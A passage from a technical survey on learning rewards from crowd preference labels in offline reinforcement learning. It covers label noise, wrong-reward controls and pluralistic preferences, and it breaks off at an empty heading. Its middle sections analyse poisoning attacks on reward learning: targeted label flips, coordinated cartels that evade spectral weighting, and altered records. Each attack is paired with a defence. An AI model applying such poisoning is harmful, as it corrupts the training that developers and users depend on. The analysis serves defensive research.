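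Yuan and colleagues think that people notice details of play that a sum of rewards doesn't capture, and that scripted labels are short-sighted. In Breakout, for example, two short clips may contain the same number of points even though one ends with the paddle far from the falling ball. A script would label the clips as equal, but a person can see that the player in that clip is about to lose a life. This explanation of the Breakout result is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others, such as a reward network that happened to train badly on the scripted labels.

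The driving tasks provide a fairer test, because Yuan and colleagues measured how often the car reached its goal instead of adding up the reward that produced the scripted labels. With IQL, the success rates on the left turn were 53% for a hand-designed reward with eight components, 52% for scripted labels and 70% for crowd labels, with standard deviations of 3 points. In one recorded case, the policy from the hand-designed reward drove into a vehicle waiting at the junction, while the policy from crowd labels stopped behind it. On the other two tasks, crowd labels did somewhat worse than the hand-designed reward (62% against 71%, and 80% against 85%). The filtered labels for the left turn matched the experts' 98% of the time, so these results reflect accurate crowd labels and don't test the effect of label errors.

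### Raising the error rate

Researchers measure the effect of label errors directly by starting with correct scripted labels and corrupting a growing share of them. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the share of noisy pairs in language-model training at 20 to 40%, so a useful test should cover at least that range.

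Yang and colleagues did this with 2,000 comparisons for each of four tasks (running, walking, standing and jumping) on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot. Their method, FB-PbRL, needs no reward model. It first learns from the unlabelled recordings how actions lead to later states, and trains a family of policies, each identified by a list of 50 numbers. It then uses the labels to find the best list and fine-tune the networks.

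With clean labels, FB-PbRL reached an average return of 846.9, compared with 631.1 for OPRL, the best competing method, and 309.1 for DPPO, another method without a reward model. At a noise ratio of 20%, FB-PbRL still exceeded OPRL's clean-label return, so it had lost at most about a quarter of its own. Near 50%, FB-PbRL and DPPO both had lower returns, and FB-PbRL's lead shrank. On a simulated two-legged robot, returns stayed nearly stable until the noise ratio reached 20%, then began to fall noticeably. All results are averages of five runs.

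The noise ratio may not equal the flip rate. Yang and colleagues first describe the noise as flipping labels, but in their appendix a corrupted label becomes either the opposite answer or a tie. If both are equally likely, a noise ratio of 50% reverses only a quarter of the labels and turns another quarter into ties, so two thirds of the labels that still choose a side would be correct. If every corrupted label were flipped, a 50% noise ratio would make the labels random, and no method could learn anything from them.

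FB-PbRL probably tolerates label errors largely because it has to learn little from the labels. In a related test, reducing the number of clean comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered its return by only about 10%. Methods that train a large network on the labels may be more sensitive to errors. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), errors in 20% of the labels changed the scores of some existing methods by up to 73%, and the paper's own method scored 31% higher than its competitors on average.

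### Good policies from wrong rewards

Before attributing a good score to good labels, we need to know how well the same algorithm would do with a useless reward. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that the answer is often "very well". They replaced the true reward in benchmark recordings with one of three wrong rewards:

- zero for every step
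- a random number between 0 and 1 for every step
- the true reward with its sign reversed

On several Hopper datasets, the policies that an algorithm called ATAC learned from these rewards were often much better than the policy that had produced the recordings, and better than a policy trained to copy the recordings. Some did better than policies trained on the true reward. They also kept the robot upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

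Li and colleagues explain this with a small grid world in which the program should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings stop early if the program touches the lava, and after a time limit if it wanders around. Once it reaches the key, it can stay there forever. The following invented version shows why the reward hardly matters. The program plans 20 steps ahead, and pessimism counts every step beyond the end of a recording as −1:

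| Recorded path | True reward | Zero | Random (average) | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the lava after 3 steps | −18 | −17 | −15.5 | −16 |
| Wandering for 10 steps | −10 | −10 | −5 | −10 |
| To the key, then staying there | 1 | 0 | 10 | −1 |

Reaching the key is the best outcome in every column. Under the negated reward, touching the lava earns a point and reaching the key loses one, but this is too little to make up for the 17 unrecorded steps after the lava. A program that copies the recordings fails because it also copies the steps that lead into the lava.

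Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the recorded behaviour a *survival instinct*. It leads to a good policy only if staying within the recordings also means doing the task well. In the grid world this is true because bad attempts produce shorter recordings. The same happens with Hopper and Walker, whose recordings stop when the robot falls.

The effect of wrong rewards depends critically on how the training data treat the ends of recordings. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the algorithm counts no rewards after a fall. Walking forever is then worth −100 and falling at once is worth −1, so the best policy is to fall at once. Li and colleagues removed the final transitions from the Hopper and Walker recordings when they used wrong rewards, so the algorithm had no data on what followed a fall and gave falling a pessimistic value.

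### The theorem and positive data bias

The theorem requires that the data cover everything the best policy would do, that the algorithm be pessimistic enough, and that the data have a *positive bias* with respect to some class of rewards. If these conditions hold, a policy trained on any reward in that class is close to optimal under the true reward, even if the class doesn't contain the true reward. The policy also rarely leaves the recorded states and actions. The remaining error shrinks as the pessimism and the amount of data increase.

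The data's positive bias is 1/ε, where ε is the largest true suboptimality among policies that stay within the data and nearly maximise some reward in the class. If the policies that stay within the data have true returns between 90 and 100, and 100 is the best possible return, a reward can lower the learned policy's true return by at most 10, however wrong it is. If their returns range from 0 to 100, a negated reward could lower it by the full 100.

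With noisy labels, the reward functions that need to be considered are usually a narrower class than all possible rewards. If label errors only make the reward model misrank policies whose returns differ by less than 5, the loss in return is at most 5, even when returns range from 0 to 100. The same data may therefore protect against careless workers but not against a reward whose sign is reversed.

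The proof relies on a pessimistic algorithm accounting for every reward that matches the given one on the recordings but differs elsewhere. One of these rewards heavily penalises leaving the data, so the algorithm in effect maximises the given reward while staying within the recordings. Li and colleagues conclude that batch learning is "doubly robust", since it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias.

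Li and colleagues prove that ATAC and several other algorithms are pessimistic in the sense the theorem requires, but they don't prove this for IQL, CQL or TD3BC, which Yuan and colleagues used. Calculating ε requires the true reward, so the theorem is more useful for explaining a good result than for predicting one. The bias can also be negative, and then staying close to the recordings moves the policy away from what the user wants.

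### Where wrong rewards fail

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five algorithms. On the locomotion tasks they used ten random seeds per setting and averaged each policy over 50 trials. Wrong rewards worked in some datasets and failed in others:

| Recordings | Reason | Result with wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper random and medium, Walker medium | Longer recordings have higher returns | ATAC and the similar PSPI generally did well |
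| Expert recordings | Staying within the data means copying an expert | Mostly expert level for Walker and the cheetah |
| Hopper and Walker medium-replay | Many different ways to stay upright | Generally worse than the true reward |
| Other cheetah recordings | All recordings last 1,000 steps | At best similar to the recorded behaviour in most cases |

The cheetah's medium-expert recordings offer a real choice of behaviour. Scores range from 0 to nearly 100, and the robot keeps going for the full 1,000 steps in every recording. With these recordings, the policy got worse as the wrong reward became more different from the true one.

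Robustness to wrong rewards also depended on the algorithm. IQL was less robust than ATAC but more robust than CQL. Li and colleagues report that CQL almost completely failed with wrong rewards on all Walker datasets, which contradicts their statement that every algorithm reached expert level on the Walker expert recordings. The decision transformer, which imitates recordings with a chosen level of return instead of maximising return, was mostly insensitive to the reward.

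They also tested 15 tasks in which a robot arm has to reach a goal, such as pressing a button. ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally succeeded about as often as, or more often than, a policy that copied the recordings. But copying often beat batch algorithms trained on the true reward, so these tasks are a poor test of how much a reward helps.

Shin had earlier found that a trivial reward is enough on many benchmarks. That finding independently supports these results, since Li and colleagues learned of it only after submitting their paper. In 2026, Yang and colleagues avoided D4RL for their main experiments because of the survival instinct. They instead used recordings of a program that explored without a task, where staying within the data is much less likely to produce the desired behaviour.

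The survival instinct makes the Uni-RLHF averages hard to interpret. A score of 73.3 with crowd labels might depend on most of the information in those labels, or the recordings and the algorithm might have produced a similar score without them. The hopper-medium-replay results are probably more informative than the average, because Li and colleagues found that this kind of dataset requires a good reward. Zhang and Kashima's Atari returns are also hard to interpret without runs on wrong rewards.

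### Running the controls

Li and colleagues recommend testing batch algorithms with wrong rewards as well as the true one. For crowd labels, this idea leads to a fuller set of training runs on the same recordings, with the same algorithm and settings:

1. the benchmark's reward, if there is one
2. a reward learned from scripted labels, if these exist
3. a reward learned from the crowd labels
4. scripted labels with 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of them flipped
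5. zero, random and negated rewards
6. a policy that copies the recordings without using any reward

The wrong rewards should have the same range as the learned reward, because some algorithms are sensitive to reward scale. All runs should also treat the ends of recordings the same way. If runs with the wrong rewards must leave out the final transitions, the learned and true rewards also need a run without those transitions.

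The run with 50% flipped labels is a useful addition to Li and colleagues' random reward, which varies widely from one step to the next. A reward network trained on random labels contains just as little information about the task, but it gives similar states similar rewards, as a network trained on real labels does.

Researchers can also flip crowd labels, but the resulting error rate is lower than the sum of the original error rate and the flip rate, because some flips correct labels that were already wrong. Flipping a random 20% of the labels when 20% are already wrong gives an error rate of 32%, not 40%.

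Three runs are far too few for most of these comparisons. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 10, three runs per reward give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only when it is at least about 31 points. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same probability takes about 17 runs per reward, and a 5-point difference takes about 64. Each run should include a new reward model and a new random choice of labels to flip. Twenty policies trained on one reward model show how much policy training varies, but they all share that model's errors.

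### Reading the results

The following results are invented. Each number is the average score of 20 runs with a standard deviation of 10, so differences of up to about 6 points may be due to chance.

| Reward | Dataset A | Dataset B | Dataset C | Dataset D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Scripted labels | 89 | 84 | 20 | 60 |
| Scripted labels, 20% flipped | 88 | 76 | 19 | 57 |
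| Scripted labels, 40% flipped | 88 | 52 | 18 | 45 |
| Crowd labels | 88 | 60 | 19 | 80 |
| Zero | 87 | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Random | 86 | 28 | 14 | 28 |
| Negated | 84 | 5 | 3 | 6 |

On dataset A, the three wrong rewards in the last three rows, including the negated reward, do nearly as well as the true one. The crowd labels also do well, but we can't use this dataset to judge whether they are good or whether one correction method is better than another. Li and colleagues propose measuring this problem by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the worst result from the three wrong rewards. With a best return of 90, the ratio is 90 / (90 − 84) = 15 for dataset A and 90 / (90 − 5) = 1.06 for dataset B. The ratio is infinite when the worst of the three results matches the estimated best return, as happened with ATAC on the expert recordings of Hopper and Walker.

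Label quality can be studied on Dataset B because 60 points of the score there depend on the reward. The useless rewards reach at most 30, while the benchmark's reward reaches 90. Crowd labels gain 30 of those 60 points, and scripted labels gain 54. The crowd's score lies between the scores for 20% and 40% flipped labels, and corresponds to about 33%. The share of crowd labels that are actually wrong could be different. Fewer errors could do the same damage if many workers shared a misconception, and more errors could be harmless if they were all close calls.

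On dataset C, crowd labels do no worse than perfectly consistent scripted ones, and both fail, so paying for better labels would waste money. Training on the benchmark's reward succeeds with the same recordings and algorithm, so the fault must lie in how the reward is learned or passed on. The first things to check are the size of the rewards, the undetermined constant and the treatment of falls. Hopper-medium-replay with CQL and the simple network shows a similar pattern.

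On Dataset D, as on Breakout, crowd labels give much better results than scripted ones. The scripted labels may leave out something that people notice, such as what is about to happen when a clip ends. To test this, we could compute scripted labels from longer clips and see whether the gap closes. If it doesn't, we would next look at the comparisons where the two kinds of label disagree.

### When there is no true reward

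Researchers usually ask a crowd for labels because no reward exists, and in that case half the rows of such a table are missing. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still judged most of their policies by predefined rewards, which a real application may not have.

If it is safe to run the policy, measurable outcomes can replace part of the missing reward. For the driving tasks, Yuan and colleagues recorded the success rate, the car's speed and how abruptly its movement changed. They describe the policies trained on crowd labels as more conservative. The speeds support this on the ordinary straight road, where the average was 12.6 with crowd labels and 13.7 with the hand-designed reward. On the left turn, however, the policy trained on crowd labels was slightly faster. Several measures give a better picture than one, but someone still has to decide how much speed to give up for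 comfort.

People can also judge the finished policy without knowing how it was trained. Yuan and colleagues trained a version of Walker whose movement could be made more or less human-like on request, and showed five people three videos made with different settings. All five correctly identified the most human-like video, and four correctly identified the least. The chance of all five finding the most human-like video by guessing is 1 in 243, so the policy clearly responded to the setting. With only three videos, the test gives little evidence of how reliably it does so.

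For ordinary crowd labels, the most useful blind test would compare the learned policy with one trained on a zero reward. Judges would see a clip of each, in random order, and choose the better one. If they chose the two policies equally often, the labels would have produced no visible improvement. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so detecting a small improvement would take several hundred. The judges should not be the workers who gave the original labels, since those workers would probably repeat their misconceptions.

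In a hospital, even a short trial of the policy may be too dangerous. Estimating the policy's return from the recordings with the learned reward doesn't help, because the estimate contains the same mistakes as the reward. The learned reward's accuracy on held-out labels is more informative, but those labels cover the recorded mix of behaviour, which may differ from what the policy will do.

Researchers can still train separate policies on the learned reward, a reward of zero and the negated learned reward, and compare which actions they would choose in recorded situations. If the choices are nearly identical, the labels hardly affect the policy, and the question is whether the recorded behaviour is good enough to follow. If the choices differ, a label error could do the most harm in the situations where they differ most, so experts should check the labels there first.

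## Adversarial annotators

The label errors discussed so far were mostly accidental. An attacker gets labels wrong on purpose and can choose which ones. (People who misreport to promote a goal of their own are a separate case, which the next section covers.)

Attacks come in three forms. A single saboteur may always give the opposite of the right answer. A coordinated group may vote together for a chosen target, such as making lunges look good. Or someone may alter a limited share of the stored records, both trajectories and labels. Worker identity numbers help against saboteurs and groups, but not against someone who edits the records.

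### Targeted and random errors

Suppose Walker's crowd gives 2,000 labels, and 120 of them compare a steady walk with a forward lunge that ends in a fall. Honest workers prefer the steady walk 90% of the time. The table shows what happens to these 120 labels when 100 of the 2,000, or 5%, are flipped:

| | For the steady walk | For the lunge | Fitted gap in favour of the steady walk |
|---|---|---|---|
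| No flips | 108 | 12 | 2.20 |
| 5% flipped at random | about 103 | about 17 | 1.82 |
| 100 lunge labels flipped on purpose | 8 | 112 | −2.64 |

Random label flips shrink the gap a little, but the same number of targeted flips reverses it and may give lunging the highest learned reward of any behaviour. Testing the reward model's accuracy on held-out crowd labels doesn't reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same reversed judgement about lunges.

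A pessimistic algorithm may still avoid lunging if the recordings contain few lunges, so an attacker who knows the recordings would promote a bad behaviour that is common in them. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that in online learning, an attacker can steer the program to a chosen suboptimal policy with little tampering. It also gives a defence that works as long as the total tampering stays below a fixed limit.

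### Learning from reversed answers

A saboteur who reverses every answer is much easier to deal with. For labels near a tie, the information factor (1 − 2e)² from the section on random errors is 0.64 for a worker who is right 90% of the time. It is also 0.64 for a saboteur who is right 10% of the time, once we know to reverse their answers. An ordinary honest worker with 70% accuracy has a factor of only 0.16, so throwing out the saboteur's labels would waste four times as much information per label as throwing out the honest worker's.

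TriTrust, the method of Hosseini and colleagues, tries to use this information. It gives every annotator a signed reliability b, which they call trust, in the Boltzmann model P("first") = σ(bd), where d is now the reward model's current gap. Each label moves b in proportion to

(y − σ(bd)) × d

with y = 1 for "first" and 0 for "second". The table applies this to annotators who judge only pairs with a gap of 2, while the reward stays fixed:

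| Labels that agree with the reward model | Average push when b = 0 | Value at which b settles |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.8 | −1.10 |

If a guesser's b happens to be 0.5, the average push is −0.46, which brings it back towards zero.

TriTrust rescales trust so that the value furthest from zero in the crowd is always 1 or −1, and gives less weight to labels from annotators whose trust is close to zero. In the earlier Walker test with one adversary, the return levelled off at about 550 without this weighting, compared with 950 for the full method.

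### TriTrust's results

Hosseini and colleagues first tested reward learning on its own, with 500 artificial trajectories and a fixed set of labels. Each of four simulated annotators labelled a different set of 256 comparisons. With three accurate annotators and one who reversed the answers, TriTrust recovered the right reward in all 200 runs when it started with equal rewards for all trajectories. The average trust was 0.84 for the accurate annotators and −0.84 for the one who reversed the answers. When TriTrust started with large random differences in reward, it succeeded in only 36% of runs.

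They then tried all 66 possible mixtures of accurate, guessing and reversed annotators in a crowd of ten. TriTrust found the right reward in about 99% of runs when accurate annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and did no better than chance when the numbers were equal. Guessers made little difference except when the numbers of accurate and reversed annotators were close.

Saboteurs who reverse only some of their answers get less negative trust. Trust settled near zero for a saboteur who reversed half of them at random, and became slightly positive for one who reversed a quarter. Both outcomes are reasonable, because labels reversed half the time contain little or no information about the true order, while labels reversed a quarter of the time still favour it on balance. But a saboteur who answers honestly except on lunges would get high trust, because a single trust value cannot reflect that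 the dishonest answers all concern the same behaviour. TriTrust therefore gives little protection against the targeted attack in the first table.

To test the effect on policies, Hosseini and colleagues added TriTrust to PEBBLE and compared it with plain PEBBLE, with RIME and with MCP, which augments the labels to reduce the influence of corrupted ones. One of the four annotators always reversed the answers:

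| Task | TriTrust | RIME | PEBBLE and MCP | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm sweeping, success rate | about 85% | about half of TriTrust's | near zero | 100% |
| Running cheetah, return | about 800 | about 570 | at most 570 | similar to TriTrust |

The results are averages of ten runs. TriTrust also kept a high success rate at opening a door, while PEBBLE's fell sharply. TriTrust's advantage was smaller when the fourth annotator guessed instead of reversing the answers. As Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge, RIME and MCP are meant to detect individual bad labels and were not designed for annotators who reverse every answer.

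A saboteur can be more useful than a guesser. With 500 comparisons on Walker, a crowd of two accurate annotators and three guessers led to a return of 263. Replacing one guesser with a saboteur raised it to 533. Across four pairs of crowds that differed only in this way, the crowd with the saboteur did better in three, and its return was 98 points higher on average over all four. The advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. Each crowd's return is an average over only five runs.

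All the policies learned online, with the annotators judging new behaviour as training went on. An early mistake about whom to trust could therefore affect which clips the annotators saw next, which can't happen with a fixed dataset. The rule for updating trust does not require new data, and the artificial test used fixed labels, but that test did not involve training a policy, so there is no direct evidence yet that TriTrust improves policies in batch learning.

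### When most annotators are hostile

Reversing the sign of every reward and every b leaves TriTrust's likelihood unchanged, as it does for other joint estimates. For example, three saboteurs and one honest worker produce the same labels as three honest workers and one saboteur would if the goal were reversed.

When training starts with equal trust and equal rewards, the larger group of annotators determines which of the two solutions is learned. When three of the four artificial annotators reversed their answers, TriTrust recovered the right reward in none of its 200 runs. It trusted those three and reversed the honest annotator's labels. Collecting more labels from the same crowd would only make it more confident in the wrong reward.

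Starting with large random gaps gave the right reward in 62.5% of these runs, but only because it made the outcome depend less on the majority. It would be useless as a defence because nobody could tell which runs had succeeded.

### Fixing the sign with trusted comparisons

Hosseini and colleagues leave the use of outside information about the sign to future work. Batch learning allows a simple check because the reward is finished before policy training starts. An expert labels a few comparisons held out from reward fitting, and the researcher counts how often the reward model's predictions match the expert's labels.

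Let q be the probability that a reward with the right sign agrees with the expert. If the reward ranks 85% of these pairs correctly and the expert is right 93% of the time, independently of the reward's errors, then

q = 0.85 × 0.93 + 0.15 × 0.07 = 0.80

A reward with the wrong sign agrees only 20% of the time. Each agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the sign is right by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each disagreement divides them by 4. If both signs were equally likely beforehand, 16 agreements in 21 comparisons give odds of 4¹¹, or about four million to one. The table shows how often the majority of the trusted comparisons will indicate the right sign:

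| q | 5 comparisons | 11 | 21 | 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 75% | 83% | 93% |
| 70% | 84% | 92% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 94% | 99% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

This small number of labels is enough because they only have to determine the reward's sign, while the crowd's labels determine everything else about it. We can also raise q by choosing pairs with large fitted gaps, since the size of a gap is the same under both signs. The crowd never needs to see these pairs, so saboteurs can't avoid detection by labeling them correctly.

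If the reward matches fewer than half of the expert's answers, the researcher reverses the sign of every reward and every reliability before training the policy. This makes the labels from a majority that consistently reverses its answers useful. If the reward matches about half of the expert's answers, neither sign is safe, because the reward may be uninformative, or right about some behaviours and reversed for others.

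A reward that is reversed only for lunges could easily pass the check, because most randomly chosen pairs contain no lunge. The trusted pairs should therefore cover each common behaviour separately. With 21 pairs for each of five behaviours, the expert would label 105 comparisons, far fewer than the 2,000 crowd labels.

Adding the trusted labels to the training data is less reliable than using them to check the learned reward afterwards. To get from the reversed reward to the right one, training would have to pass through rewards that fit the crowd's labels badly, and 21 expert labels among 2,000 are too few to make that happen.

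### Coordinated minorities

Parisi and colleagues analysed how their spectral method performs when some annotators form what they call a cartel. Its members try to match an agreed target instead of the truth, and make independent errors in doing so.

Suppose 20 honest workers are each right 70% of the time, and the members of a cartel give the agreed answer 95% of the time. The agreed answer is right half the time. When every worker labels every comparison, the covariances are:

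- two honest workers: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- two cartel members: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- an honest worker and a cartel member: 0

The covariance table now contains two patterns, one for each group, and the leading eigenvector follows the stronger. For n workers whose covariances all equal c, the strength is 1 + (n − 1)c:

| Group | Strength |
|---|---|
| 20 honest workers | 4.04 |
| 3 cartel members | 2.62 |
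| 5 cartel members | 4.24 |

In this example, the method works perfectly against a cartel of three, giving its members no weight, whereas a majority vote would still count their votes. But with a cartel of five, the method gives no weight to the honest workers, although they are 80% of the crowd. A majority vote would still be right about 80% of the time when the cartel's target is wrong.

Parisi and colleagues promise robustness only against a "small enough" cartel. The size limit depends on both the number and the accuracy of the honest workers, and a crowd of mediocre workers is easy to dominate. A second strong pattern in the covariances is a warning sign, and Parisi and colleagues conjecture that each additional independent cartel adds another. However, an honest minority with different preferences produces a similar pattern, so the covariances alone can't justify removing anyone. Chhan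 and colleagues redefine "cartel" to include such minorities.

A more careful cartel would be harder to stop, because better estimates of its members' average reliability would make the combined labels worse. If its five members agreed to answer correctly except on lunges, which appear in 6% of comparisons, they would agree with the honest workers more often than the honest workers agree with each other. The spectral method would then give each member about twice an honest worker's weight. On lunges, the five would outvote the 20 honest workers more often than not, while a plain majority vote would usually be right.

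### Altered records

In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) study an even stronger attacker in batch learning. The attacker inspects all N records and can change up to εN of them in any way, including the trajectories. The remaining labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Nothing is known about who gave which label, so the defence can use only ε and the records.

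The method assumes that d known features describe each state and action, and that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of them. The probabilities of the next states must also be linear in the features. The method has to learn the reward weights, θ.

It estimates them by *trimmed likelihood*, which looks for the weights and the (1 − ε)N records that fit each other best:

maximise over θ and S: sum of log P(label | θ) over the records in S

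Because the attacker may have altered trajectories as well as labels, the method first filters out records with suspicious features. It then starts with all weights at zero and alternates between keeping the records with the most probable labels and refitting θ to them. It stops when a round improves the fit by less than ε².

The lunge example shows when trimming works. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 comparisons involve lunges, with honest labels split 450 to 50, and the attacker flips 100 of the 450. The split becomes 350 to 150, and the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 0.85. If all other comparisons are closer calls, trimming removes 100 of the 150 labels that favour the lunge. The split is then 350 to 50, and the fitted gap rises to 1.95.

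If only 120 comparisons involve lunges, the attacker leaves eight labels favouring the steady walk and 112 favouring the lunge. Trimming then removes the eight because they contradict the fit, so only labels favouring the lunge remain. Each behaviour therefore needs enough unaltered comparisons to outnumber the altered ones, even when the dataset as a whole has good coverage.

### A pessimistic choice of reward

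When coverage is uneven, the trimmed estimate may be far from the true weights. Mandal and colleagues therefore keep a *confidence set* of all weights that fit the records almost as well, with an average log-likelihood at most ζ below that of the estimate:

ζ = 6εH√d + (2d/N) log(HN/δ)

H is the number of steps in a trajectory, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The second term shrinks as the number of records grows, but the first doesn't, because the attacker's share of them stays the same.

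The policy then maximises its return under the least favourable reward in the set:

maximise over policies: minimum over θ in the set of (return of the policy − return of the recorded behaviour)

The method must subtract the return of a reference policy, such as the recorded behaviour, because comparisons show only differences in return. Suppose lunging gains 0.8 over the recorded behaviour under one reward in the set and loses 0.5 under another, while a steady walk gains 0.3 under one and 0.2 under the other. The method chooses the steady walk because its worst case is a gain of 0.2. Ordinary pessimism would not help if the recordings contained many lunges, but this version can because it is also pessimistic about the rewards.

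### The three bounds

The suboptimality an attacker can cause depends on the data's coverage. *Uniform coverage* requires the compared trajectories to differ sufficiently in every direction of the feature space, and ξ measures how much they differ in the weakest direction. The *relative condition number* α compares the data only with the target policy, which is usually the best one. It is the largest ratio, over all directions, of the variation the target policy would produce to the variation in the data. The *generalised coverage ratio* ν measures how well the data cover the target policy's average features. The bound that uses ν also requires α to be finite.

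| Coverage | Bound on suboptimality, up to constants and logarithms | ε needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ξ | (H³ + √(Hd)) ε / ξ | about ε/2 |
| Relative condition number, α | H²dκ√(αε) + H^(5/4) d^(3/4) (αε)^(1/4) | ε/16 when ε is small |
| α and generalised coverage ratio, ν | νκH²d^(3/2) √ε | ε/4 |

The constant κ is large if some comparisons have an almost certain answer. The first bound grows slightly faster than ε, and the full statement has another factor that grows exponentially with the size of the trajectories' features. The theorem also requires ξ to be at least 5ε. If we take a behaviour's share of the comparisons as a rough measure of ξ, the theorem covers an attacker with 5% of the records only if every behaviour appears in at least 25% of comparisons.

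The fourth root in the second bound comes from how the method searches for the least favourable reward. It repeatedly runs an existing batch algorithm that tolerates corrupted data, and each run gives only the highest possible return. The method must estimate from many of these values how the return changes with θ, which magnifies the error. The number of runs grows as H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³, far too many for a robot task. For the third bound, Mandal and colleagues designed a new algorithm that also outputs the average features of the policy it finds. These features show directly how the return changes with θ, so the number of runs grows only as 1/ε.

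Enough labels eventually make up for random flips. But none of these three bounds shrinks to zero as N grows, because an attacker who controls a fixed share of the records controls more labels as the dataset grows.

The bounds describe how the loss scales, but they are too loose to guarantee much for a task like Walker. With 100 steps, ten features and all unstated constants set to 1, the total reward cannot exceed H√d, or 316, so the first bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.03% of records, even when ξ is 1. In the same example with ε = 5%, the first term of ζ is 95, whereas a reward model that only guesses has an average loss of 0.69. The confidence set would then contain nearly every plausible reward, including the true one with its sign reversed, and the safest policy would be to repeat the recorded behaviour.

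### Neural rewards and an unknown fraction

The guarantees don't apply to the neural reward models used in most of the experiments described earlier, because those models learn their own features. Mandal and colleagues expect that the method for uniform coverage could be extended to more general models. The other two methods rely on the best achievable return being a convex function of θ, which makes the search for the least favourable reward manageable. This convexity no longer holds with a neural network, and they write that new proof techniques would be necessary.

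Experimental evidence is also limited. Mandal and colleagues mention preliminary simulations in a large grid world with linear rewards, and leave tests on practical problems such as training language models to future work. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several interacting agents, with a separate preference label for each agent in every comparison. It again assumes a linear model and an attacker who can change a fraction ε of the records.

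The methods also require the researcher to estimate ε, which determines how many records to trim and how large the confidence set should be. A guess that is too low leaves altered records in the fit, while one that is too high removes more honest labels and makes the policy more conservative. Zhang (2022) showed in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that when data has ordinary rewards but lacks full coverage, no algorithm can adapt to an unknown ε. Honest errors make ε harder to estimate, because any that don't fit the Bradley–Terry model also count towards it.

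A researcher who can't measure ε can still limit it while collecting labels. If no worker may label more than 20 of 2,000 comparisons, five accomplices control at most 5% of the labels, provided that each person can open only one account. Assigning each worker's comparisons at random from all behaviours also makes a targeted attack much weaker. If 6% of the 2,000 comparisons, or 120, involve lunges, the five accomplices would label about six of them, too few to reverse the gap.

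## Annotators who want different things

An honest worker whose goal differs from everyone else's can look careless or even malicious. Reliability models score each worker against one reward or one right answer, so they treat disagreement as error even when people want different things and no single answer is right.

### How a careful minority loses its influence

Suppose 70 workers prefer a fast walk and 30 an upright one. The two groups favour the same clip in 70% of comparisons, and everybody picks the wrong clip by their own standard 10% of the time. A single reward model will mostly follow the larger group. If it ends up matching that group's preferences exactly, the workers look like this:

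| Worker | Right by own standard | Agrees with the reward model | Weight in a log-odds vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, careful | 90% | 90% | 2.20 |
| Minority, careful | 90% | 66% | 0.66 |
| Majority, careless | 66% | 66% | 0.66 |

A minority worker's label matches the model's when the groups agree and the worker doesn't slip, or when the groups disagree and the worker slips. This happens 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time, so the worker receives no more weight than a majority worker who is wrong a third of the time. The 30 minority workers supply 30% of the labels but only 11% of the total weight, and retraining with these weights moves the reward even closer to the majority's.

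If the groups disagreed in every comparison, minority workers would match the reward only 10% of the time. A model with signed reliability, such as TriTrust, would then reverse their labels and count them as support for the fast walk, making a 66% majority look like a 90% one.

The tests of BoRaEM, TriTrust and Deep Crowd-BT could not reveal this problem, because they used either questions with a correct answer or simulated annotators who shared one true reward. Some research on "diverse" preferences also assumes a shared reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 annotators for each task, who all judged by the benchmark's reward and differed only in how randomly they chose, how short-sighted they were, how often they slipped and how readily they called a tie. The method pulls the reward model's internal representation of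 every state towards one fixed distribution, which keeps the predicted rewards in a narrow range. This makes sense when there is one true reward to recover, but if annotators were split into two camps, it would only produce a steadier compromise between them.

### A single reward as a voting rule

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions the annotator followed. They proved that a single Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to such labels ranks the options by *Borda count*. This voting rule scores each option by the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the other options.

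The theorem assumes that the pairs are drawn uniformly at random, that there are unlimited labels, and that the model can give each option any reward at all. The proof uses the fact that the slope of the loss is zero at its minimum. Leaving out a small penalty on large rewards, this means that for every option a

sum over other options c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over c of the share of people who prefer a to c

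The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is a's actual number of wins. Predicted wins rise with an option's reward, so an option with more actual wins must have a higher reward.

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three gaits A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A:

| Gait | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
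| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% | −0.99 |

A policy trained on this reward will use gait B, although a majority ranks A first. The fitted rewards imply that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. No single set of rewards can match the preference shares for all three pairs of gaits. Because everyone prefers B to C, the fit raises B's reward and overestimates its support against A.

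### Which gait should win?

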